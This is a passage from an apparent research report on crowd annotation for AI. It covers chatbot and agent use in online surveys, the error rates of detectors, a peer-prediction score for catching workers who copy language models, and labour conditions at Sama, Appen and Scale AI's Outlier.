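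| Xu and Malkin, July and August 2025 | Suspicious pasting or an admission of AI use | 83.7% | 8% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Responses that an automated check flagged as an agent | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026 | Failure on at least one of five tests for agents | 41.0% | 6.0% |

The rows do not show a trend over time. The 2023 studies set out to count people who asked a chatbot for help with a single answer, and the studies of agents may miss those people. The Prolific figures for 2023 and 2025 also come from different tasks, and a survey about their own opinions gives people less reason to use a chatbot than writing a medical summary does.

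### The platforms' own detection tools

Prolific offers researchers an "authenticity check" that looks for AI agents. In the company's test, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). This is a strong result, but a tool that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none out of 124. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the claim because Prolific had not made the tool available to outside researchers.

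Pew independently tested Sentry, a CloudResearch tool that screens people before a survey with a few questions and a check of their device and location. Sentry normally blocks anyone who fails, but Pew let everyone continue so that it could compare their answers. Pew also used four trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station.

| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry |
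|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% |
| Problematic answers to an open-ended question | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% |

Sentry removed more than twice as many people as the trap questions did and improved the data by about the same amount. Mercer could not determine how many of those people were genuine. The test is also weak evidence of how well Sentry detects AI, because Sentry mainly targeted careless and dishonest respondents, and few survey answers looked like a chatbot's.

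### False accusations and refused pay

Whether a requester can fairly refuse to pay a worker flagged by a detector depends on how many workers use AI and on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of workers who use a language model and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. The table shows the results for 10,000 workers.

| Share of workers who use a model | Users flagged | Innocent workers flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
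|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but when few workers use a model, there are many more honest workers for it to flag by mistake. If 5% use one and a requester refuses to pay anyone flagged, most of the workers who go unpaid will be honest.

The tests from Zhang and colleagues show the same effect. If they catch every agent and wrongly flag the same share of people online as in person (2.4%), then almost four in ten of the respondents they flagged on Prolific were human, compared with fewer than one in 25 on Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because the 2.4% rate is based on only about five people who failed in person.

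Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct an overall estimate for such errors. In the 5% example, the detector flags 925 workers, or 9.25%. Subtracting the expected false alarms and adding the users it is expected to miss brings the estimate back to 5%. The 35.4% estimate for Prolific in 2023 used a correction of this kind. But the correction doesn't identify which of the 925 workers were wrongly flagged, so a detector accurate enough to estimate how common AI use is may still be too inaccurate to decide whether to pay a particular person.

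Some requesters do refuse to pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who hire crowd workers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers, 44 had seen ones they believed a language model had written. Seventeen of these 44 rejected submissions, and seven said they withheld payment. The figure of seven may be too low, since rejecting a submission on Mechanical Turk also cancelled the payment.

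Their reasons were often weak. Of the 44, 28 relied on a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and 28 relied on unusually fast work. Speed is an inconsistent sign of AI use. In the 2023 study on Prolific, workers who admitted using AI took 22% less time than the others. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, the people flagged for AI use took longer, a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be due to chance.

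A worker on Mechanical Turk who was falsely accused could lose access to future tasks as well as the dollar for that one. If every requester had used the detector in the table and rejected whatever it flagged, honest workers would have lost an average of one submission in 20. After 100 tasks, about 38% of them would have had an approval rate below 95%, the usual minimum for academic surveys.

A requester can avoid this by paying for suspicious answers, even if it then leaves them out of the data. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI, and workers in the 2023 Prolific study were told they would be paid even if they admitted breaking the ban on AI. This protects honest workers, but the requester may pay for answers it cannot use, and workers who use a chatbot still get paid.

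## A method for scoring workers who may be copying a language model

The 2023 classifier could recognise ChatGPT's summaries because each was about 100 words long. But many annotation tasks require only a choice, such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot answers is better. A click on "toxic" looks the same whether the worker or a model made the decision, and these tasks often have no answer key. In *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for such tasks that measures how much a worker's answers have in common with other people's, beyond what a language model could have supplied.

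### Ordinary peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how informative each worker's answers are about other workers' answers. The simplest version rewards agreement, which fails when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic, and careful workers judge each comment correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two careful workers would agree on 82% of comments, while two workers who always click "not toxic" without reading would agree on all of them.

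Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by subtracting what they called "blind agreement", which is how often one worker's answer to a question matches the other worker's answer to a different question. The two workers who never read the comments agree 100% of the time on different comments too, so they score 0. The careful workers agree about 76% of the time on different comments, so they score 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06.

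*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. On a five-point scale, one worker may choose "A is slightly better" where another chooses "A is clearly better". If this pair of answers occurs on the same question more often than chance would predict, the method counts it as agreement.

These methods assume that workers' only source of information about each question is their own careful judgement. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, objected that people can often reach agreement by judging something easier. Students who grade each other's essays could all base their marks on length or spelling. Gao and colleagues proved that when such shortcuts exist, no general scheme based only on workers' reports can guarantee that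 careful work earns the most.

A language model is a very convenient shortcut. Suppose a model calls half of all comments toxic, and careful people agree with it 70% of the time, whichever answer it gives. They agree with each other on 75% of comments. Ordinary peer prediction gives these scores:

| Pair of workers | Agree on the same comment | Agree on different comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
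| Two careful people | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| One careful person and one who copies the model | 70% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Two who copy the model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A copier scores slightly lower than a careful worker when paired with careful workers, but twice as high when paired with another copier. Once more than one in seven of a worker's peers are copying, copying earns a higher average score than careful work, and it takes far less time.

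### Comparing questions that the model answered alike

Zhang and colleagues remove this advantage by having the requester run the same questions through a language model. The requester then groups the questions by the model's answer, with the comments it labeled toxic in one group and the rest in another.

For each question a worker answered, the requester randomly picks a peer who also answered it. The worker gains a point if the two agree. The requester then picks another question that the peer answered, from the same group, and compares the peer's answer to that question with the worker's answer to the original one. The worker loses a point if these match. For yes-or-no questions, the expected score is:

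Sᵢ = Σₖ P(Z = k) × (Aₖ − Bₖ)

Sᵢ is the score of worker i. Z is the model's answer to a question, k is one of the possible answers, and P(Z = k) is the share of questions to which the model gave that answer. These questions form group k. Within the group, Aₖ is how often the worker agrees with peers on the same question, and Bₖ is how often they agree on different questions. Σₖ is the sum over all groups. For longer scales, the method uses the workers' answers to determine, for each group separately, which pairs of answers count as agreement.

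For example, among the comments that the model called toxic, careful people might say "toxic" 70% of the time. When two of them label the same comment, they might agree 75% of the time. On two different comments, they would both say "toxic" 49% of the time and both say "not toxic" 9% of the time, so they would agree by chance 58% of the time. Their score is 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17.

A worker who copies the model always says "toxic" in this group. That answer matches a careful peer's 70% of the time on the same comment and 70% of the time on a different one, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers agree every time in both comparisons, so they also score 0. The other group gives the same results with the answers reversed, so the overall scores are 0.17 for careful people and 0 for copiers. Someone who works carefully on a random half of the questions and copies the rest would score 0.085.

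Careful workers can agree with the model most of the time and still score well. They earn their points when they disagree with it, because they tend to do so on the same comments as each other.

The score is unreliable for a worker who has answered only a few questions. If the requester makes one comparison of each kind per question, a worker in this example who copied 20 answers would reach 0.17 by luck about 11% of the time. With 73 answers, this would happen about 1% of the time. The method would have been useless in an experiment like the one in 2023, where almost every worker did a single task.

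### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real annotations. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. Five people judged each comment, and the average worker judged 73. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Two ordinary annotators and two experts rated each pair.

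Nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced a random share with simulated cheaters. Some copied every answer from a language model (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, or one of the small models Gemma, Mistral and Phi). Others answered at random, in the same proportions as the whole dataset, or gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0 and 20% of the workers.

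The researchers compared their score with four others: simple agreement, ordinary peer prediction, the Dawid-Skene estimate of each worker's accuracy, and a count of agreements on answers that differed from the model's. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Simple agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Dawid-Skene | Agreement that differs from the model | Zhang and colleagues |
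|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new score was only slightly better than ordinary peer prediction on the comments, but much better on the chatbot answers. It was best or tied for best in 15 of the 20 combinations of task and model. Its main advantage was consistency, as its lowest average was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for Dawid-Skene and 0.67 for ordinary peer prediction.

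Dawid-Skene did better on the chatbot answers when the copiers used GPT-3.5, Mistral or Phi, reaching 0.97 against 0.93 with Phi. These models' choices probably differed enough from people's that workers who copied them stood out as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues also note that older methods work well when there are few copiers or when each uses a different model.

Even 0.85 is too low for deciding whether to pay someone, because a cheater would outscore an honest worker in 15% of comparisons. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. They may have had harder questions or been cheating too. A requester could more safely use the scores to judge a whole dataset, or to choose which workers to check by other means.

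Zhang and colleagues also tried a rougher version on written answers, using reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 ratings of points such as clarity and novelty, and the researchers removed what these ratings shared with a model's review before comparing reviewers. This caught simulated cheaters better than comparing the ratings directly, but the researchers call it a preliminary step.

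### When the score can fail

The method works only if the requester's model resembles the one that workers copy. Suppose workers use a model that differs from the requester's on 10% of the questions in each group. Two of them agree on every question, but they would agree by chance only 82% of the time, so they score 0.18, slightly more than two careful people.

A requester who doesn't know which model workers use can calculate the score with several models and keep each worker's lowest result. This worked well in a test where copiers chose between two models and the requester had answers from both, but it might not catch someone who used a third. Having a model's answers to half the questions was enough for the score to beat ordinary peer prediction in almost every case.

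Using the same model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can give different answers when asked twice. Zhang and colleagues measured how much two sets of model answers still had in common after grouping. Two sets of human answers had more in common in 99 of 100 combinations. The exception was GPT-4 on the chatbot answers, where a crowd of only copiers could outscore a crowd of careful people. The method still did well there in the main test, because at most a fifth of the workers were copying GPT-4 and their peers were mostly human.

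A careful worker's score also depends on having careful peers, because agreeing with a copier adds nothing to it on average. In the toxic comment example, a careful worker's score falls from 0.17 to 0.085 if half of their peers copy the requester's model, and to 0.034 if 80% do. Copiers still average 0, but random variation makes the smaller gap hard to detect. The tests included at most 20% copiers, which is below the estimates of AI use in the 2023 writing tasks.

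Simple copying is easier to catch than selective mixing, in which a worker combines their own judgement with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that mixing can score higher than honest work. In one version of their example, two honest workers agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 62% by chance, for a score of 0.28. If each instead answers "not toxic" only when their own judgement and their model's answer are both "not toxic", they agree on every question and would agree on 68% by chance, which raises their score to 0.32.

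Zhang and colleagues consider this strategy unrealistic, because the workers still have to judge every comment themselves. A more tempting approach is to let the model answer first and change only what looks wrong. This saves time and leaves some human judgement in the answers, so it might earn a respectable score. The simulations did not include workers who did this.

Gao and colleagues instead recommend having a trusted person evaluate a random sample of the items. The requester pays workers according to how well they match those evaluations, and pays a fixed amount for the rest of the items. Gao and colleagues proved that these simple checks can require fewer trusted evaluations than a scheme that combines them with peer prediction, although Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the necessary scale.

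Like test questions, spot checks may barely distinguish a copier from a careful worker on matters of opinion. In the example, a careful worker would match a trusted person's opinion 75% of the time and a copier 70%, so a requester would need hundreds of checks per worker to tell them apart.

### Better models and use by platforms

The score depends on people agreeing about something the model misses, which becomes rarer as models get better at predicting human answers. Suppose careful people answer "toxic" 95% of the time when the model's label is "toxic", instead of 70%, and their exceptions are as strongly correlated as before. Their score falls from 0.17 to about 0.04, roughly the size of the random variation for a worker with 73 answers. If the model predicted every answer, careful workers would score 0 too.

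By then the requester would have little reason to buy those answers, since it could get the same ones from the model. The valuable questions would be the few on which people still differ from the model, but the requester would need many more answers to tell which workers had judged them carefully.

The score may also reward shared mistakes when questions have a right answer and the model is more accurate than people. In that case, what people still have in common after grouping may be their errors, such as confusing two similar snakes. This matters less for preference labels.

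How closely models match human annotators depends on the task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's overall agreement stayed about the same. It did for film ratings, but the study could not establish this for judgements of political claims. A model that passes this test could still miss the exceptions on which people agree, so the test does not show that the conditioned score would fail. Zhang and colleagues used only models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for people who copy a current one.

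No annotation platform appears to have announced that it uses such scores, although vendors disclose little about their checks. Prolific looks for chatbot use only on free-text questions, through signs such as pasting and switching tabs. Its check for AI agents covers all types of question but looks for automated behaviour. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, the checks examine how people complete a study and ignore what they answer. There would be little for the checks to detect if someone read a chatbot's choice on a phone and clicked the same option.

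Paying workers by these scores would also be difficult. The requester would have to buy at least two answers to each question, and careful work might not raise a worker's pay by much. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several peer prediction methods on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. All the methods gave fairly low rewards for extra effort because the students often disagreed.

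## Outsourcing firms: OpenAI's contract with Sama and Google's with Appen

Voting, test questions and peer prediction are all ways to judge workers by their answers. An AI developer can instead pay an outsourcing firm to hire and supervise annotators, at a price that must cover managers and offices as well as wages. OpenAI's contracts with Sama in Kenya and Google's contract with Appen, which supplied search raters in the United States, are unusually well documented. A journalist obtained details of Sama's prices and payslips, and Appen, whose shares trade in Australia, disclosed what it earned from Google.

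### What OpenAI bought from Sama

In 2021 OpenAI was building a detector for violent, hateful and sexually abusive text that it later used to filter ChatGPT's answers. To train the detector, OpenAI needed examples that people had labelled. It began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama that November, according to Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023).

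The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total and set a price of $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled passages of about 100 to well over 1,000 words. Perrigo interviewed four of them and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents. Sama disputed parts of his account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
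| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The disputed targets matter for the quality of the labels as well as for working conditions. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read. A worker with a target of 150 passages would have to skim the long ones or save time on the others, while one with a target of 70 could read almost everything in full. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling.

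All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a passage about sexual abuse. Sama paid a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was explicit, on top of a basic salary of about $170 for the most junior workers.

### From $12.50 to $1.44

The most junior workers, called agents, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, about 11% of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. The other 89% included the tax on agents' wages, and Sama said it also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and the quality analysts who checked the agents' work, so it was not all profit.

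Supervisors' wages could also come out of the price charged for agents' work. Suppose Sama charged only for agents' hours, and ten agents needed two quality analysts and one team leader. The agents take home $1.44 an hour, the analysts $2.00, and the leader $3.74, the top of Sama's stated range. In an hour the team brings in $125.00 and takes home $22.14, or 18% of the price. The remaining $102.86 has to pay for taxes, benefits, rent, counselling, sales staff, management in San Francisco and any hours that Sama could not bill. Sama did not say how much each cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate its profit from the contract.

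Agents' wages were a small part of the price. Doubling an agent's take-home pay of $1.32 would have added about 11% to what OpenAI paid, before tax and any matching raises for supervisors, so a low price from the client does not by itself explain the low wage. Sama also based pay on the local labour market. Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies.

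### How the OpenAI work ended

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Earlier that month it had started a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI and had delivered 1,400 of them. A billing document listed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the pilot began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it never wanted such images and that it had not opened them.

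All four workers told Perrigo that managers had given another explanation, blaming a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, in which its employees reviewed posts showing executions and child abuse. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would end. Both explanations could be true, since a company under scrutiny for one kind of disturbing work had good reason to drop another.

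Sama ended the contract to protect itself and, by its own account, its staff. But most of the workers moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which was 29% of an agent's basic pay and bonus combined, and others lost their jobs. Some workers had told Sama's managers they needed the work to support their families.

### Raising US raters' pay from $10 to $14.50

Appen supplied people who rated Google's search results and advertisements, and later the answers of its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. Many of the American raters worked for RaterLabs, an Appen subsidiary whose only known client was Google. Some earned $10 an hour. Michelle Curtis, a rater and union member, told Computer Weekly that she had not had a raise in eight years.

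Google had announced a minimum of $15 an hour, with benefits, for its suppliers' staff. In *Thousands of Alphabet Contract Workers Secure Historic Pay Raise*, the union project CODE-CWA said the raters' pay directly contradicted that standard. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that RaterLabs also limited raters to 29 hours a week, which left them without health care or sick leave. Google replied that its suppliers managed all the terms of employment.

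RaterLabs raised pay to $14 or $14.50 an hour, depending on experience, from January 2023. The raise followed months of campaigning by the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company. The union estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people benefited, according to Vice's *Workers Who Train Google's Search Algorithm Finally Got a Raise*. Weekly pay for someone who had earned $10 an hour and worked the full 29 hours rose from $290 to as much as $420.50. The union announced another raise that February, according to *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (Alba, 2023).

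Organising was risky for raters. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard "dangerous". Appen then dismissed six raters, citing business conditions, although it had just emailed them several times offering bonuses for longer hours. They filed a complaint with the US labour relations board, and Appen reinstated them within weeks. They also received back pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

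### Google leaves Appen

On January 20, 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by March 19. Appen had no warning, according to its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). Google had provided $82.8 million, or 30%, of Appen's $273.0 million revenue in 2023.

Google attributed the decision to a strategic review. Silva reports that Google told the Guardian it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to "new suppliers". In *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), the union said that at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada would be affected and would get no severance pay. It blamed a system in which workers had no say. It added that many raters had chosen the job because they were ill or disabled, cared for relatives, or lived where they couldn't get better wages.

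Google left Appen about a year after the raise, but the timing does not show that higher pay was the reason. Google did not name the new suppliers or disclose their rates, so it is unclear whether the move reduced raters' pay.

Appen planned to cut its annual costs by $13.5 million and close its offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle, according to its *Update on cost management* (2024). At least 100 direct employees lost their jobs. Silva could not find out how many independent contractors lost work.

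The company partly recovered. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) reports that revenue excluding Google grew by 16% in 2024, largely because of generative AI projects. That growth added about $31 million, while revenue from Google fell by about $69 million. The raters who had lost projects did not necessarily get work on the new ones.

### How vendors pass costs on

Appen's disclosures allow an estimate of how a lower price would affect pay. In 2023, its gross margin on Google's work was 26% after what it called crowd expenses. Appen therefore spent $74 of every $100 from Google on its crowd worldwide, leaving $26 for staff, offices, software and any profit. The crowd's share was much larger than the 18% in the Sama example, partly because home-based raters needed no office and the $74 was before workers paid tax.

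If Google had cut its price by 10% and Appen had kept its $26, the crowd's share would have fallen from $74 to $64, or almost 14%. If Appen had instead raised the crowd's pay by 10% at the same price, its own share would have fallen from $26 to $18.60. A vendor with thin margins therefore has a strong reason to resist raises unless the client pays for them.

A client that uses several vendors can apply this pressure without asking for lower wages, by comparing prices and sending more work to the cheaper firm. According to Silva, TELUS has warned that clients who consolidate their contracts may push for lower prices. Appen said its revenue was unpredictable because its large customers could change their spending priorities quickly. A firm in that position can protect itself by using short contracts, part-time hours and independent contractors, whom it can stop paying when the work runs out.

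Buyers also leave vendors for reasons unrelated to price. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. Fortune (2025) reported that rival developers feared Meta would learn about their plans. OpenAI phased out its work with Scale, and Google, which had reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, prepared to leave. A month later, Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors.

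### Supervision and speed

Unlike requesters on Mechanical Turk, Sama's managers hired each worker, put them on a shift and could see who was at the desk, which made it much harder for someone else to do the work. Quality analysts checked the labels, and workers could ask OpenAI's researchers about difficult cases. One worker asked whether a story in which consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, but the document containing her question doesn't include an answer.

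This supervision was expensive compared with having several people do the same task independently. A requester who paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.44 an hour would have spent $1.73 an hour including Amazon's basic fee, so $12.50 would have bought about seven hours of work. Seven independent answers to an easy question could be more accurate than one supervised answer, but Mechanical Turk gave requesters no comparable way to train workers, offer them counselling or keep confidential material in one office.

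Outsourced annotators don't always work in a supervised office. Appen's raters in the United States worked from home, so Appen could confirm who was on its payroll but could not see who was rating a page. Sama's work for OpenAI ended months before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show whether supervisors can stop annotators from using a chatbot. Supervisors would have a better chance if they controlled the computers and could see the screens.

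A worker whose identity is certain can still be careless, especially under time pressure. Alba (2023) reports in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to check some answers. The subjects included medication doses and state laws, and the raters needed no expertise in them. Under their instructions, raters were to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a quick web search, and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness.

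Stackhouse said an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews and that some raters were assessing tone or presentation rather than accuracy. A quick judgement may be enough to assess tone, but three minutes is very little time to check a dose of blood pressure medicine. The raters' accounts are evidence of rushed work, but Alba's report doesn't measure how many ratings were wrong.

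### Was there a race to the bottom?

Silva warns that data work can start a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken labour protections to attract the work, and gives Kenya as an example. The phrase also describes vendors cutting wages to undercut one another. If vendors were doing this, pay would be low compared with similar local jobs and would tend to fall over time.

Kenya has no single minimum wage, so a salary can be double one legal minimum and close to another. When Sama's agents were taking home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. This comparison slightly understates Sama's pay, because take-home pay is after tax and legal minimums are normally set before tax. According to BigDATAwire, Sama told Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage.

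Fairwork's ratings are more systematic, but it had assessed only four of the 30 vendors Silva identified. All four scored below five out of ten for working conditions. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and only one protected workers' freedom to organise. Appen told Silva that it had since introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI said it had similar safeguards and called Fairwork's evaluation overly subjective. Such commitments can keep pay at or above the legal minimum if the vendor counts all the hours worked.

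Pay at these two firms rose. The raters' hourly rate went up by as much as 45%. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month in August 2025, which was 47% more, before adjusting for inflation, than the 21,000 that agents on the OpenAI project had received as basic pay. Two firms can't represent the whole industry, and both had faced public criticism that smaller vendors may have escaped.

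There is some evidence that work moved to countries with lower wages. Accenture, another Google supplier, had American staff writing example answers for Bard. It briefly assigned them obscene and graphic material, and after one of them complained, the project abruptly ended for the US team, while some of their counterparts in Manila carried on. Meta moved much of its content moderation from Kenya to Ghana, according to Heyworth's student policy report, *Wellbeing in Crisis*. Neither account compares pay before and after the move, and Meta was also facing lawsuits in Kenya.

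Governments may also compete for the jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing work so much that it has in effect sided with Meta, though this is an opinion about a case on hate speech rather than labour. Overall, there is good evidence that vendors paid close to local minimums and that clients could leave them quickly, but much less evidence that wages fell steadily.

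### Unions and lawsuits in Kenya

Most of the Kenyan lawsuits concern content moderation, in which workers decide whether posts may stay on a social network. Sama, which also sold annotation, provided this service to Meta from Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies in 2022, alleging that misleading job advertisements had drawn people into traumatic work. Sama called the allegations inaccurate.

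In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and let its $3.9 million contract with Meta end, cutting about 200 jobs. Moderators sued over the dismissals and alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the replacement vendor, not to hire former Sama staff. Meta replied that it was not the moderators' employer and that a Kenyan court had no authority over a foreign company. A judge rejected the jurisdiction argument in April 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta appealed and lost in September 2024 (Musambi, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*).

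More than 150 moderators who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in May 2023. Annotators later set up their own group, the Data Labelers Association. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its campaign for better conditions. In 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers could join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*).

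Sama kept other work for Meta until April 2026, when Meta ended that contract too. Sama tried and failed to keep the work, then announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). It had employed just over 3,000 people in Kenya the year before.

Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators had sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was closing and selling its assets, and blamed the lawsuits, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Losing the Meta contract seven months earlier probably contributed to the closure, since it had supported a large part of the Nairobi business.

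Sama's closure makes it more important for the workers to establish that Meta is liable, because a company in liquidation may not be able to pay everyone it owes. The 2024 ruling decided only that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, renewed its call that month for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argued that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

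## Scale AI's Outlier: screened accounts, resold accounts and unusable work

Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016, recruited workers through two online platforms and never met them, whereas Sama's managers could see who was sitting at each desk. Remotasks focused on data annotation, and Outlier, which opened in 2023, pays people to write prompts for chatbots and judge the answers. Both have supplied work to some of the largest AI developers, including Google.

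### From sign-up to payment

Applicants to Outlier give their name, address and phone number, confirm the number, and submit identity documents, tax information and payment details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that much of this process is automatic, which lets the company add workers quickly. Workers call a verified account "ready to task". *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that Remotasks also set qualification exams and used software to monitor performance.

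Passing these steps does not guarantee work. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier's terms of service rule out any "promise of work" between the company and the worker. Workers use their own equipment and decide which tasks to accept. They usually don't know who the client is, because projects have code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics.

Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and a worker claims a task by clicking on it. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes this system using a study by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works, which interviewed 35 workers in Europe. Software allocates the work using data about each person's performance and behaviour. When a batch runs out, workers cannot tell when the next will arrive, and Outlier does not pay them for the time they spend waiting. A worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that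 emails announcing new tasks sometimes came at about 1 am, and that the tasks were gone by morning.

The workers in the DiPLab study usually had about twenty minutes for a task, and their pay fell by half if they took longer. Some projects paid nothing after a final cut-off. An American teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. With time running out, the teacher had fixed one but could not find the other, and risked being paid nothing.

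Unpaid training lowers the effective wage further. John, the British worker who spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened, started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. If he received $15 for every paid hour, he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour.

Other Outlier workers gave AlgorithmWatch lower estimates of their pay, counting all their unpaid time, of about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are rough figures from individuals, and AlgorithmWatch did not have payslips for a larger group. They are still far below the $30 to $40 an hour that workers in the DiPLab study remembered from Outlier's recruitment advertisements.

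Outlier can also remove a worker before paying for finished work. One person in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing chatbot answers and earned roughly $20 to $30, or about $1.30 to $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing.

### What an account from a richer country is worth

Outlier bases its rates on what is customary in the country where an account is registered. This makes an account from a rich country valuable to someone in a poor one. Suppose a worker would earn $4 an hour on their own account and $15 on a British one for the same task. The worker gains by using the British account if they keep more than 27% of the $15, and the account holder receives the rest without doing any work.

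The table uses John's $15 rate and a $35 rate that an account seller quoted to AlgorithmWatch. It assumes the worker keeps 40% or 50%, the two shares that came up in AlgorithmWatch's investigation. The last column shows how many paid hours the worker would need to earn $238, Sama's minimum monthly salary in Kenya in August 2025.

| Rate on the account | Worker's share | Worker's hourly pay | Holder's income per hour | Paid hours to earn $238 |
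|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 40% | $6.00 | $9.00 | 40 |
| $15 | 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | 32 |
| $35 | 40% | $14.00 | $21.00 | 17 |
| $35 | 50% | $17.50 | $17.50 | 14 |

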